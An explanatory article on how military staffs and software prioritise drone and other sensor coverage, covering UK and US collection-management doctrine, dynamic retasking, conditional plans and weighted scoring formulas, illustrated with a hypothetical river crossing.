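# Human control over sensor prioritisation in military unmanned systems

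## What is sensor prioritisation, and which people take part in it?

Sensor prioritisation means deciding which places, objects or feeds get limited sensor time, machine analysis and human attention first. A feed is the stream of data, such as video or radar returns, from one sensor. Military unmanned vehicles in the air, at sea and on land now collect far more data than their crews can monitor, so every picture that reaches a commander depends on such a choice, even if nobody made it deliberately.

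In a hypothetical case, a battalion commander plans to cross a river before dawn and has three drones, each with one camera. Seven places need watching: two bridges, a ford, a wood on the far bank, a village, a suspected gun position, and the road that enemy reserves would use. The commander wants to know which crossing the enemy has left unguarded, so the drones go to the bridges and the ford. Software scans the three feeds for armoured vehicles and sends alerts to the operator, who supervises the drones, with those nearest the river first. At 03:40 a patrol hears engines to the east. The commander now needs to know whether the reserves can reach the river before the battalion does, but no drone is watching the road.

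The operator stops watching one of the bridges and sends that drone east. The reserves are travelling in lorries, and the software misses them because it is set to detect only armoured vehicles. Someone adds lorries to its settings. The convoy then appears in the list of alerts, but it ranks below a string of parked vehicles near the ford because it is eight kilometres from the river, so the commander still does not have the answer even though the camera is pointing at the convoy.

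### Where to point, what to analyse, what to show

Three decisions contributed to that failure: where a sensor goes and points, which feeds software analyses and what it looks for in them, and which results a person sees. Without software, these decisions are hard to tell apart because the person who aims the camera also watches the picture. When software analyses the feed first, different people can control each decision at different times. In the example, the operator controlled the camera, but whoever configured the software before the mission had already decided what it would detect and how it would rank the alerts.

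Ukraine's forces work with the same separation every day. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, an article by a US Army warrant officer who spent six months with the American assistance group for Ukraine, describes an operator watching thirty live video feeds on one screen. The operator chose them from a larger pool, filtering by unit and area in Vezha, the video module of Ukraine's DELTA combat system. Detection software called Avengers checks the connected video in the background and shows an alert when it finds a probable vehicle. A person then reviews the image, classifies the object as far as the evidence allows, and publishes it to a shared map.

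This operator can choose among many feeds but has much less control over where the cameras go. Many of the drones belong to other crews, so an operator who wants a better angle has to ask the crew, which DELTA allows by secure chat. Choosing feeds also does not change what the Avengers software searches for, which is mainly vehicles and military equipment. If a commander starts asking about foot soldiers, the operator could choose the right feeds and still get few useful alerts.

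### Why somebody has to choose

The problem remains even with many drones. Hunder (2026), in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*, reported that Ukrainian and Russian troops launch thousands of unmanned aircraft at each other every day, in a war with a front line of about 1,200 kilometres. Even at that density, a camera that zooms in far enough to identify a vehicle no longer shows the ground around it, and each extra aircraft adds a feed that a person or software must examine.

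The vehicle also has to transmit the data its sensors collect. In *Solutions for Scalable Situational Awareness in Remote Autonomous Systems*, Jagarlamudi, Lee and colleagues describe scheduling algorithms that send some data first when bandwidth is short. Designers generally build these algorithms for particular network conditions, and the algorithms adapt poorly when bandwidth fluctuates. Processing the data on board reduces the load on the link, but onboard computers work best with steady, predictable volumes. When the volume jumps, the vehicle has to pass work to a ground station or a cloud service over a link that an enemy may be jamming. A crew can therefore point a camera where it wants and still miss something because the aircraft sent other data first.

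The people who look at the pictures also take part. According to The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015), a 24-hour patrol of one area took a full-motion-video crew of 30, compared with 10 pilots and 10 sensor operators at the ground control centre. Those figures predate the detection software now in use.

No force could staff today's volume of video on that scale. Ukraine's DELTA combat system carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (2026). In March 2026 Ukraine opened an archive of combat drone footage to its allies. The archive holds more than two million hours and grows by over five terabytes a day, according to Ritters's *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (2026). One person watching 2,000 hours a year would need more than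 a thousand years to watch it all.

It is harder to establish how much of such material people still examine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* gives a figure of more than 100,000 drone video streams a month for the ministry's detection software. The ministry may not count streams the same way in both statements, so a share calculated from the two figures would not be meaningful. The nearest published proportion is for satellite images. Defense Daily's *10,000 “Operationally Relevant” Commercial EO Images Provided to NGA Per Week* reported that companies supply 50,000 commercial images a week under one US programme, and that analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles imagery and mapping for the US military and intelligence services, use about 10,000 of them, or one in five. The 50,000 are raw files,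 though, so the remainder cannot all be counted as useful images that nobody opened.

NGA's director told a House subcommittee in April that the data the agency takes in will more than triple by fiscal year 2032 (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). Its analysts already use computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to decide what to examine first. But Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at the agency, maintains in *Sensing the Threat* that US organisations still do most imagery work by hand, with analysts scanning pictures, identifying objects and judging changes themselves. Pierson is pressing for faster adoption and so has a reason to overstate how much is done by hand. Steckler (2026) gives a compatible account in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, however, saying that the AI US forces use consists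 mostly of narrow applications that help people process data.

The search is laborious. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, Bredenkamp's predecessor, said that a traveller's face fills about 80 percent of an airport camera's view, while the objects that NGA looks for from space fill 0.00002 percent, a figure he intended as rough. The owners of these objects are often trying to hide them.

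Software relieves that burden but creates another, because its detections also need review. In May 2025, MeriTalk (2025) quoted Whitworth on using AI to sift the "millions" of detections the agency gets each day (the article prints "detectors"). No workforce can review that many, so software now has to rank what other software has found.

### Who decides what

The commander decides what information matters. A commander's information requirement is something the commander needs to know to make a particular decision, such as which bridge to use. Only the commander knows whether that decision has changed, although others may guess that it has.

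The collection manager is a staff officer who links the commander to the sensors. Staff follow a formal procedure to turn the commander's questions into collection requirements, each naming something a sensor could observe, with a place and a time. The collection manager ranks these requirements and matches sensors to them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations* uses "direction" to mean the whole activity of identifying requirements, prioritising them and allocating collection assets. Software is starting to take on part of this work. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes a planned service that would continuously offer collection managers options for tasking satellites, based on standing needs and new events. The manager would still choose among the options the software generated.

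A crew then carries out the task. Clausen's *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* describes how the US Air Force divided the work when it flew both the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper. An air operations centre decided where the aircraft would go and on what mission, and ordered any changes. The pilot flew the aircraft, the sensor operator worked the camera turret, and a mission intelligence coordinator kept in touch with the unit on the ground and told the crew about changes in weather, terrain and threats. At another site, imagery analysts watched the live feed and made fine distinctions, such as between a woman holding a child and a man holding a gun.

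Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, looked for what such crews have in common across different aircraft and boats. They interviewed 27 experts and sorted the work into three roles:

- The vehicle operator watches the health of the vehicle, its path and any obstacles, and decides whether to reroute.
- The sensor operator watches the quality of what the camera or other payload collects, and adjusts the sensor or the collection plan when quality drops.
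- The mission commander watches the crew, the airspace and the needs of whoever asked for the information, and weighs the importance of the mission's tasks against one another.

The mission commander is a different person from the commander whose question started the mission, and works within priorities someone else has set. If the sensor operator wants another pass for a sharper picture while the vehicle operator wants to leave ahead of bad weather, the mission commander has to decide.

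Analysts exercise power less visibly, by deciding what a picture means and whether to report it. The crew or another analyst can challenge a wrong report, but a decision not to report usually leaves nothing on the map for anyone to challenge.

People in these roles can work at the same time instead of passing reports along a long chain. In the American practice that *Borrow What Works* criticises, an intelligence section validates a report, then a headquarters ranks it, before an order comes back down. DELTA lets the reconnaissance crew, the analyst and the local commander work on the same record at once, and the commander can change an object's priority while the crew keeps watching it. The article argues that the US Army should buy DELTA, and it focuses on speed. It has little on what happens when two commanders want the same drone, beyond the remark that higher headquarters can redirect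 effort.

### When one person supervises several vehicles

In some crews one person already serves as both vehicle operator and sensor operator. Cook and Smallman described the US Department of Defense's goal as a single supervisor who would use a suite of automation to do the work of two or three people across several vehicles and missions at once. They asked their experts to imagine this arrangement about twenty years ahead, in the early 2030s. They also noted that earlier attempts to give each operator more vehicles, including one with the Predator, had limited success.

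Most crews are still some way from that goal. In August 2026, Steckler found that drone autonomy was improving but still required significant pilot involvement. Hunder reported in June that pilots still flew most of the drones in Ukraine.

Three people in a control station have to discuss their priorities. When the mission commander tells the sensor operator to stop watching the bridge and look at the road, both hear the reason and either can object. Where the roles do merge, a lone supervisor has nobody to discuss priorities with, and some of what the crew would have talked through becomes software settings that stay the same until somebody remembers to change them.

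The general name for this way of working is supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for automated systems, monitors them and steps in when necessary, while the automation handles the moment-to-moment work. An operator today may read a drone's oil level and engine temperature directly, whereas a supervisor is more likely to check that the software reading them is working properly. The supervisor's job has fewer manual tasks but is not obviously easier. Cook and Smallman counted monitoring and detecting problems among its most complex parts, and pointed out that future supervisors will have the same limits of attention and memory as today's operators, however much the vehicles improve.

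A supervisor therefore depends heavily on situation awareness, a person's knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. In the river example, it would mean knowing that lorries are on the eastern road, recognising them as the enemy reserve, and expecting them to reach the river before the battalion does. Engineers sometimes use nearly the same phrase for a machine's ability to perceive and respond to its surroundings, as Jagarlamudi and colleagues do. Either can exist without the other. In the example, the software registered the convoy once someone had added lorries to the settings, but the commander did not know about it.

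Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's output without enough checking. The familiar form is acting on a false alert. With sensor prioritisation, operators may also assume that a feed without alerts has nothing in it. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Smart weapons* reports that Avengers detects 70 percent of the enemy equipment shown in Vezha's video streams. At that rate, about three in ten items raise no alert, and an operator who checks only the alerts will probably miss them.

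People can also trust software too little. Pierson describes imagery analysts who treat automated detections as only advice, even where the models outperform people working alone. According to Pierson, these analysts go back to checking by hand because they are personally accountable for judgments that may lead to military action and have little doctrine on how to handle a machine's confidence scores. Tens of thousands of streams arrive every day, so an analyst who rechecks everything leaves most streams unwatched.

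## How does a commander's question become a task for a sensor?

The battalion commander first asked which crossing the enemy had left unguarded. Staff cannot give a drone that question as a task, because a camera cannot directly show that a crossing is unguarded. They have to translate the question into something a camera can show, and do the same for everyone else who wants to use the same three drones.

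The UK Ministry of Defence's *Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance* (2023) sets out this whole process, although its preface describes some of its concepts as exploratory and "not yet wholly agreed". British forces use NATO doctrine wherever possible, but GlobalSpec's standards catalogue entry, *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, lists NATO's October 2022 manual on the subject as restricted.

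### From the question to the order

The process starts with the commander's most important questions, called critical information requirements. Intelligence staff break each intelligence question into smaller ones, checking at each stage whether information on file already answers them. They stop at essential elements of information, which are questions narrow enough for specific information to answer. For the battalion, one might be whether enemy soldiers occupy the ground around the ford. The staff record the breakdown in an intelligence collection plan, which, despite its name, does not authorise anyone to send a sensor.

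Some requests skip that breakdown. A company about to raid a farmhouse may want a drone overhead for protection rather than to answer an intelligence question, so its headquarters submits a separate request explaining what support it needs and why. The requester should describe the result they want and leave the choice of sensor to specialists. If the company asks for a view of the farmhouse rather than a particular drone, another aircraft or a foot patrol could provide it when that drone is broken.

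Collection staff then check that the sender of each request has the authority to make it, that nobody has already collected the information or plans to, and that the request is realistic. It must also specify a narrow area, period and part of the electromagnetic spectrum, such as visible light, heat or radio. The staff return faulty requests with advice, merge duplicates, and rank the rest according to the commander's intent and stated priorities. They then turn the ranked requests into collection requirements. For the ford, the requirement might be thermal video of both banks between 22:00 and 02:00, sharp enough to show a person lying down.

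The collection manager now looks for a sensor that can do each job. As well as finding a suitable camera, the manager has to consider the weather, enemy threats to the aircraft, legal limits, and whether the requester has a secure connection that can receive the pictures. The UK Ministry of Defence also includes the availability of analysts, because a drone over the ford does not meet the requirement if nobody is free to process its video. The manager may need several sensors for one requirement, or may be able to meet several requirements with the same flight.

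The result is the collection task list, which contains the approved tasks in order of priority and, where necessary, priorities for redirecting sensors later. Collection operations managers, who work in the headquarters that control the sensors, turn the list into orders that state what to achieve but not how. A collection task order normally directs one sensor or unit, a separate order directs the analysts, and a mission-type order coordinates several units. Because the camera and the analysts can receive different orders, a change sent to one may not reach the other, as the battalion found with the lorries.

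A large operation may have separate staffs for these steps. In a brigade, one team may both rank the requirements and plan the flights.

### The same steps in American doctrine

US staffs follow a similar process but use different terms. The U.S. Army's *Plan Requirements and Assess Collection* (2014) divides the commander's critical information requirements into priority intelligence requirements, which concern the enemy, terrain, weather and civilians, and questions about friendly forces. *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, Evans and Harrington, 2025) draws on the manual's 2021 edition and other recent manuals to define the next two steps. An indicator is information that reflects an adversary's intention or capability regarding a course of action. A specific information requirement states exactly what to find out about an indicator, where and when,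 and staff base their collection requirements on it.

In the 2014 manual's example, a commander wants to know which hostile groups are carrying out attacks that destabilise an area. One indicator is that people are renting flats and houses without living in them. A specific information requirement might then be to find out whether anyone enters a named building after dark during the next three nights.

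The British and American terms correspond only roughly. The Army dropped "essential elements of information" from its own doctrine in 2014, while US joint doctrine still used the term. Applied to the river crossing, the steps look like this:

| UK term | Nearest US Army term | River example |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's critical information requirement | Priority intelligence requirement | Which crossing has the enemy left unguarded? |
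| Smaller questions on the way down | Indicator | Soldiers digging trenches or laying mines near a crossing |
| Essential element of information | Specific information requirement | Do enemy soldiers occupy the banks of the ford between 22:00 and 02:00? |
| Collection requirement | Collection requirement | Thermal video of both banks during those hours, sharp enough to show a person |
| Collection task | Task to a subordinate unit | One drone watches the ford from 22:00 |

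### What happens when the sensors run out

The collection manager works down the ranked list, assigning sensors to each requirement until the sensors run out. In the battalion's case, the bridges and the ford use up all three drones, and the other four places get none.

The U.S. Army tells staff to rank each requirement by how well the requester has justified it, how specific it is, how much it matters to the operation and when the answer is due. A requirement's importance to the requester counts for more than the seniority of the requester's headquarters. A battalion's question can therefore rank above a division's if the division's success depends on the battalion.

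Each requirement should also have a "latest time information is of value", a deadline that leaves time to process the information, send it and make the decision. If the battalion commander must choose a crossing by 03:00 and wants fifteen minutes to think, the answer has to arrive by 02:45. If the analysts need half an hour, the drone must take its pictures by 02:15.

Working down a list is simple, but it can waste capacity. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of an uncrewed aircraft that can spend 12 hours on a mission, so that watching one place for 24 hours takes two missions. A top-ranked requirement of that kind uses up flying time that could have provided twelve separate two-hour looks at other places, ignoring travel. The collection manager therefore goes back over the first allocation to see whether a different order or route would satisfy more requirements. (Planning software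 can compare whole schedules instead, using numerical weights.)

Requirements below the cut-off may still get a sensor in other ways. An aircraft on its way to an important target can film less important places as it passes. A crew with time to spare can take an extra task if it does not interfere with the main one, but this is not a reliable way to get essential information. Collection managers can also ask to borrow sensors meant for other purposes, such as the targeting camera on a combat aircraft, or use people who are already in the right place. In the river example, the patrol that heard engines acted as a sensor, although nobody had assigned it to watch the road.

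If none of this works, the staff can pass the requirement to a higher or neighbouring headquarters. Otherwise they tell the requester that the requirement was not selected, and carry it into the next planning cycle if it is still valid. Where a sensor can meet only part of a requirement, they ask whether a partial answer would be useful.

### When the question changes

British doctrine distinguishes three kinds of tasking by when the request arrives. Deliberate tasking goes through the full process, with time to plan and brief the mission. Ad hoc tasking adds an urgent request after the staff have issued the task list but before the mission begins. The later the request arrives, the more important it must be to justify the disruption. Dynamic tasking redirects a sensor during its mission to a new, more urgent requirement.

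If the battalion commander had asked about the eastern road the previous afternoon, the request would have been deliberate. If the request had come after the task list was issued but before the drones launched, it would have been ad hoc. The request is dynamic because it came at 03:40, with all three drones in the air, and there is no time for a board to meet.

Under the UK Ministry of Defence's rules, a collection operations manager can approve the change. The manager weighs the new task against the commander's priorities, the current plan and what the sensor can do. Written procedures must state how far the manager's authority extends, which decisions the manager must refer upward, and to whom. Command decides whether to divert a surveillance aircraft to something other than surveillance, such as a show of presence.

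The request can be an "8-liner", a standard eight-line message that staff may send by any agreed means. Most changes happen over secure chat between the requesters, the sensor's controllers and the collection operations staff. Staff must record the decision and, where possible, add details of the task afterwards so that others can assess how well the collection worked. The rules for dynamic requests do not require staff to record what the sensor stopped watching or to warn the person who was relying on it, even though staff must inform a requester whose requirement loses out during planning. In the river example, a company commander waiting for news of the bridge could take the silence to mean that nothing had moved.

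American doctrine gives the decision to redirect a sensor to slightly different people. In the U.S. Army's 2014 manual, the intelligence staff recommend the change and the operations officer orders it. For aircraft under a joint command, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 2-0, Intelligence* (2023) says that the joint force commander identifies and approves urgent requirements in advance, so that the air commander can consider them during a mission. A team under the senior intelligence duty officer in the air operations centre then arranges the change with liaison officers for both the aircraft and the analysts. Involving both reduces the chance that the camera will move without the analysts adjusting their work to match.

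Redirecting a drone does not by itself update the commander's list of questions. To update the list, the staff have to propose a new critical information requirement, get the commander's approval, derive new collection requirements and issue an amended order. In the Army's process, a working group of operations and intelligence officers can propose changes, but how often it meets depends on the unit's procedures and the pace of operations. Until the list is updated, the drone collects information on the new question while the rest of the headquarters still ranks requests by the old one.

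### Where the commander's intent gets lost

Many of the failures start with how the requirements are worded. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Priority Intelligence Requirements (PIRs)* (2022) reported that many intelligence officers struggle to use PIRs to collect information and inform decisions. Three years later, Cline and colleagues described the same difficulty, finding that PIRs are often too broad for daily work and that even indicators are not specific enough to direct a sensor. A staff that stops at either level can send a drone to "watch the eastern approaches" without telling its operator what would count as an answer. Their evidence comes largely from Army training observations and earlier reports on lessons learned, which show that the problem recurs but not how often it harms decisions.

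A precisely worded requirement can fail too, as the one for armoured vehicles did when the reserves came in lorries. The U.S. Army's checklist for a complete requirement includes the reason behind it as well as the place, time and activity. An operator told only to "report armoured vehicles" may not mention lorries, but one who knows that the commander is worried about reinforcements might realise that they matter.

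Another risk, which the Army's manual warns about, is that merging similar requests can lose what each unit wanted to know. Suppose one unit asks whether the enemy is guarding a bridge and another asks whether the bridge can carry tanks. If staff combine these into a single requirement to "observe the bridge", a sensor five kilometres away may answer the first question without showing the condition of the supports, which the second unit needs. The manual tells staff to preserve the intent of each original request and record which requests they have combined.

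Priorities also go out of date. Cline and colleagues attribute some of this to unclear responsibilities. Intelligence chiefs often give the requirements to one section, and other sections then contribute too little. The collection management team often lacks the people to keep revising the requirements during large-scale combat. They propose that the fusion cell, which combines reports from different sources, write the requirements and indicators. Specialists in each type of intelligence would write the specific information requirements, and the section following current operations would judge whether the collection was still helping the commander. This would use the people who know most about each step, but would add handovers between sections.

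Disputes over a shared sensor also distort priorities, though formal doctrine has procedures for settling them. On a large British operation, a joint working group tries to settle the conflict among staff officers and sends whatever it cannot resolve to a joint collection management board. When joint force commanders dispute the use of aircraft that support more than one of them, the US Air Force refers the dispute to a superior they share. A combatant commander, who is responsible for US forces across a region or a worldwide function, can also give a subordinate control of an aircraft while keeping the power to set its collection priorities. The unit flying a drone may therefore have no right to put its own questions first.

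The UK Ministry of Defence advises commanders against dividing flying time equally between units as a compromise. Sensors work best when concentrated at decisive places and times, because several together can find a hidden target or cover for one that fails. If two units each get a drone for half the night, both may be without one during the half hour when they most need it.

Some requirements outlive their purpose. The U.S. Army tells staff to delete those they have satisfied, and the deadline on each requirement gives them a reason to question the others. That deadline depends on the staff's estimate of the timetable, so it has to move when the operation runs early or late. An unanswered requirement is easier to overlook than a satisfied one because no report arrives to prompt its removal. Under British doctrine, it goes forward to the next cycle as long as it remains valid, which usually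 only the requester can judge. Once the battalion has crossed the ford, its commander has little reason to think about the old request to watch it, and a drone may keep returning there while newer questions go unanswered.

### Plans that change with the situation

Agreeing in advance what should happen if the situation changes can shorten the delay. British forces already do this on a small scale through "contracts", which mission planners arrange between particular sensors and units. In the UK Ministry of Defence's example, an aircraft with radar that detects moving vehicles warns a unit when anything comes within five kilometres. An aircraft with a video camera then goes to look, without anyone having to submit a new request.

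Flanagan, Lungulescu and Richey (2024), in *Rethinking Collection Management to Better Track Mobile Targets*, a paper for the US research organisation MITRE, propose extending the idea to a library of conditional plans. They argue that existing systems plan collection around fixed places, which works badly for targets that move. Staff can list every place a target might go, but the list soon becomes too long. They can schedule collection at regular intervals, but the intervals may not suit what the target is doing. Combining several kinds of sensor is more promising, but it often requires approval from several authorities, and the target has probably gone by the time the last one agrees.

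Each plan in the proposed library would cover a type of target, what it is doing and the conditions around it. It would specify which sensors to use, how often to look and how much priority to give the task. A ship in port might need only an occasional check. It would need more frequent checks while sailing in a straight line across open ocean, and even more frequent checks, with different sensors, if it began manoeuvring through heavy traffic. Each plan would also cap the share of sensors that one target could take.

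The method has an "orchestrator", which could be people, software or both, work out when and where another look would be useful, and a "scheduler" assign an available sensor. For looks due within about an hour, the scheduler chooses from the sensors within reach. For later ones, the orchestrator sets time windows and conditions, and sensor owners commit to the plan without yet fixing the exact sensor, time and aiming point. The plan has to change if the target does something unexpected.

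The strongest argument for this approach is that the authorities settle their disagreements before the target moves. It also lets an urgent look at a medium-priority target go ahead of a routine look at a high-priority one. The US government's National Intelligence Priorities Framework ranks subjects for intelligence collection, but it changes slowly and doesn't account for what a target is doing at a given moment. Flanagan and colleagues want to keep that ranking while adding the danger a target currently poses and how much a new look would reveal. A missile launcher fuelling for an announced exercise would then get lower priority than the same launcher fuelling when an attack seemed likely.

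The paper also acknowledges serious drawbacks. Sensor owners may reserve capacity for a target that then moves elsewhere, forcing them to cancel. Advance approval tends to be slow when several authorities must agree, and the agreement is often too general to guide the people carrying it out. Changing it later is difficult. The intelligence community has tried and failed several times to agree on a common measure of how much a piece of intelligence is worth. The paper offers no trial results, but suggests starting with a pilot that tracks commercial ships before moving to harder targets.

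The conditions themselves also pose a difficulty, because the paper assumes that planners can list a manageable number of target types and situations. That seems reasonable for warships, bombers and tanks, but less so for an enemy who moves troops in ordinary lorries. The library also sorts its plans by what the target is doing, but a commander's needs can change even when the target behaves as expected.

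For the river crossing, the staff could have written a conditional plan the day before. If anyone reported engines to the east before 04:30, one drone would leave its bridge for the road and the analysts would search for vehicles of every kind. That would have saved minutes at 03:40, but only if somebody had thought of the road and had not limited the search to armoured vehicles. And if the commander had called off the crossing at 03:30, the drone would still have gone east after the report of engines unless someone had remembered to cancel the plan.

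## How does software turn priorities into sensor assignments?

Planning software can compare whole plans and pick the one with the highest score, whereas a collection manager works down a ranked list. To do this, the software needs a formula for scoring plans, called an objective function, and a number for each requirement instead of a rank. The numbers show how much more important the bridge is than the road, not just that it comes first, which matters when the less important place is far easier to see.

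### Scoring a plan

The simplest objective function adds up what a plan is likely to achieve:

V = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

V is the value of the plan and n is the number of requirements. Each w is a weight that sets how much one requirement counts relative to the others, and the weights here add up to 1. Each p is the chance, between 0 and 1, that the sensor assigned to a requirement will answer it. A requirement with no sensor has a p of 0. The commander's priorities determine the weights, while distance, weather and the type of sensor determine the chances.

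Suppose the battalion at the river is down to two drones, one with radar and one with a video camera. Three requirements remain: whether the bridge is still unguarded, whether the artillery at the suspected gun position is preparing to fire, and where the convoy on the eastern road is heading. Each drone must take a different place. The chances of getting an answer, which are invented, are as follows:

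| | Bridge | Artillery | Convoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar drone | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Video drone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

There are six possible plans. The table below scores each of them twice, with the weights in the order bridge, artillery, convoy.

| Radar drone | Video drone | Weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery | Bridge | **0.61** | 0.37 |
| Artillery | Convoy | 0.35 | **0.56** |
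| Bridge | Convoy | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Convoy | Bridge | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Bridge | Artillery | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Convoy | Artillery | 0.13 | 0.19 |

In the first set of weights, the bridge matters most to the commander. The best plan puts the radar on the artillery and the video camera on the bridge, for a score of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.61. The second set swaps the weights of the bridge and the convoy, as the commander might after hearing about the reserves. The best plan then moves the video drone to the convoy, for a score of 0.56. The commander still wants to know about the bridge, but it goes unwatched because two drones cannot cover three places.

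A person can check six plans by hand, but ten drones and twenty places allow about 670 billion. Computers can solve a simple matching problem of that size quickly, but real plans also involve routes, timings and sensors that do several jobs in turn. In *Operational Value of Information*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Wuppertal in Germany, Langheim (2024) notes that sensor scheduling is NP-hard, meaning no known method finds the best schedule quickly in every case. Software therefore usually produces a good approximation.

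In *Mission-driven Sensor Management based on Expected-Utility and Prospect Objectives*, a 2014 paper from Delft University of Technology, de Groot, Krasnov and Yarovoy write that most research has gone into that search. They focus instead on what the formula should reward. If the formula rewards the wrong aim, a better search only finds the plan that best satisfies that aim.

A sensor can also split its time between jobs. In one of Langheim's examples, a radar is following aircraft A and searching for new ones when it has to start following aircraft B as well. It could look at A half as often, which makes its estimate of A's position less accurate and raises the risk of losing A. It could also spend less time searching and perhaps miss a third aircraft. Software can use the same kind of formula to choose how to divide the radar's time, with p rising as a job gets more of it.

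### How a small error moves a whole drone

If the artillery's weight stays at 0.3 and the bridge's weight is w, the convoy's weight is 0.7 − w. Near the point where the best plan changes, the radar stays on the artillery and only the video drone's position changes. The drone adds 0.8w to the score at the bridge and 0.7 × (0.7 − w) on the convoy. These amounts are equal when w is 0.49 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.33. If the bridge's weight falls below that, the software moves the drone to the convoy.

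At a bridge weight of 0.34, watching the bridge scores 0.482 and watching the convoy scores 0.462. Lowering the weight to 0.32 changes the scores to 0.466 and 0.476, so the software sends the drone to the convoy instead. The best score falls only from 0.482 to 0.476, and an operator who saw only that score would have no reason to suspect an important change. The gap between the scores of the best plan and the runner-up is more informative, because a narrow gap means that the choice depends on differences too small for anyone to have judged.

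Commanders do not express priorities in hundredths, so somebody has to turn a remark such as "the convoy now worries me a bit more than the bridge" into numbers. Weights of 0.34 for the bridge and 0.36 for the convoy would be a fair attempt. With those weights, the best plan still assigns drones to the bridge and the artillery. A ranked list would have covered the convoy first because it has the highest weight of the three, but here it gets no drone because the camera is more likely to get an answer at the bridge.

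The estimated chances of success can also be wrong. With the same weights, the drone would move if its chance of success on the convoy were 0.76 instead of 0.7. Staff may take such figures from a manufacturer's data or from trials in better weather. Van Norden (2010), in *Sensing what matters*, a thesis on sensors aboard Royal Netherlands Navy ships, warns that sensors will not perform to specification in unforeseen circumstances, and that such circumstances are "normal."

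Adding up the requirements also assumes that each answer is useful by itself. If the commander will cross only when the bridge is unguarded and the guns are silent, learning about only one of these may not help, but it still raises the total.

### Where the value comes from

The formula works with any weights, so designers need a way to choose them. They have mostly based the value of a sensor look on how much it reduces uncertainty, how much it serves the mission's goals, or how much danger it could avert.

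Uncertainty is the easiest of these to calculate. The software keeps a list of possible situations and a probability for each. It measures its uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely and zero when one is certain. It then estimates how much each look would reduce the entropy. If the bridge is as likely to be guarded as not, the entropy is 1 bit, and a perfect look would remove all of it. If there is a 90 percent chance that the road is empty, the entropy is about 0.47 bits, so a perfect look at the road would remove less than half as much uncertainty.

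This approach needs no opinion from the commander, but it can therefore send sensors to collect information the mission does not need. If four groups are equally likely to be the one holding a market in a village, the entropy is 2 bits, so a drone would go there before the bridge. De Groot and colleagues object that information nobody can use in the current mission is unnecessary and may be a distraction. Extra precision can also be worthless. Brown (2008), in *The Value of Information in Multi-Objective Missions*, a master's thesis at the University of Sydney, points out that locating a target more precisely than a weapon's blast radius does not change where anyone aims.

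Goal hierarchies start from the mission instead. Hintz and McIntyre patented a method that arranges goals in a lattice, a network in which broad goals include narrower ones, and divides value among them according to their position. Langheim adapts such a lattice for fighter aircraft. Air superiority is at the top, aims such as avoiding threats and engaging enemy aircraft are further down, and the sensor tasks of searching, tracking and identifying are at the bottom.

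For the river crossing, the top goal might be to get the battalion across safely, with a value of 1. The staff could give 0.3 of that value to avoiding artillery fire and 0.7 to crossing where the enemy is weakest. They might then split the 0.7 into 0.5 for watching the bridge and 0.2 for watching the convoy, which produces the first set of weights in the example. When the commander starts to worry about the reserves, the staff can change that split to 0.2 and 0.5 without changing the other values. They can also explain every weight by tracing it back to the mission.

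A lattice does not show whether a sensor can detect its target or has already observed it. The bridge keeps its weight of 0.5 a minute after a drone has filmed it clearly, unless something else in the formula reduces the value of another look. The weights also remain human judgments, even if repeated multiplication makes them look precise. De Groot and colleagues raise a related objection to formulas that add up the priority and quality of each task. They argue that these formulas replace the problem of defining usefulness with the problems of defining priority and quality, and that a system can carry out its tasks without the mission succeeding.

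Goals also change during a mission. *Dynamic goal instantiation in goal lattices for sensor management* (Hintz and Malachowski, 2005) describes software that adds goals to a lattice as they arise and can later remove them. Designers define the set of goals the software can add, and their connections to existing goals, beforehand. The software cannot add a goal for troops travelling in ordinary lorries, for example, if nobody has defined one.

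Risk-based methods give priority to whatever could do the most harm. In van Norden's system for Dutch warships, several pieces of software estimate what an object is, and when their estimates conflict, the system requests a sensor to help identify it. The system sets the priority of that request by the greatest risk the object could still pose. A small boat that might be carrying explosives is ranked as if it were carrying them until sensor data rule that out, and then its priority falls. This method suits a ship that a single missed threat could sink. In a busy harbour, though, dozens of unidentified boats could rank near the top together, and the method would do little to show which to check first.

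Risk also leaves out opportunities, such as an unguarded ford that threatens nobody but could decide the battle if found. De Groot and colleagues therefore give each asset a value, whether the user wants to protect it or capture it, and multiply that value by the chance that the user will hold it securely when the mission ends. A threat must be detected, identified and intercepted in time. The calculation multiplies the chances of these steps, so extra radar time adds no value where no interceptor could arrive soon enough.

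Even this formula may not match what people want. In one simulation, a radar had to protect two assets with values of 0.8 and 0.4. Maximising the sum gave them survival chances of 0.77 and 0.60. De Groot and colleagues then changed the formula to follow prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains, losses and uncertain outcomes. People tend to accept a lower average payoff in exchange for certainty. In one experiment, 80 percent of 95 participants preferred a sure 3,000 to an 80 percent chance of 4,000, which is worth 3,200 on average. The changed formula gave survival chances of 0.81 and 0.48, making the more valuable asset safer and the other less safe.

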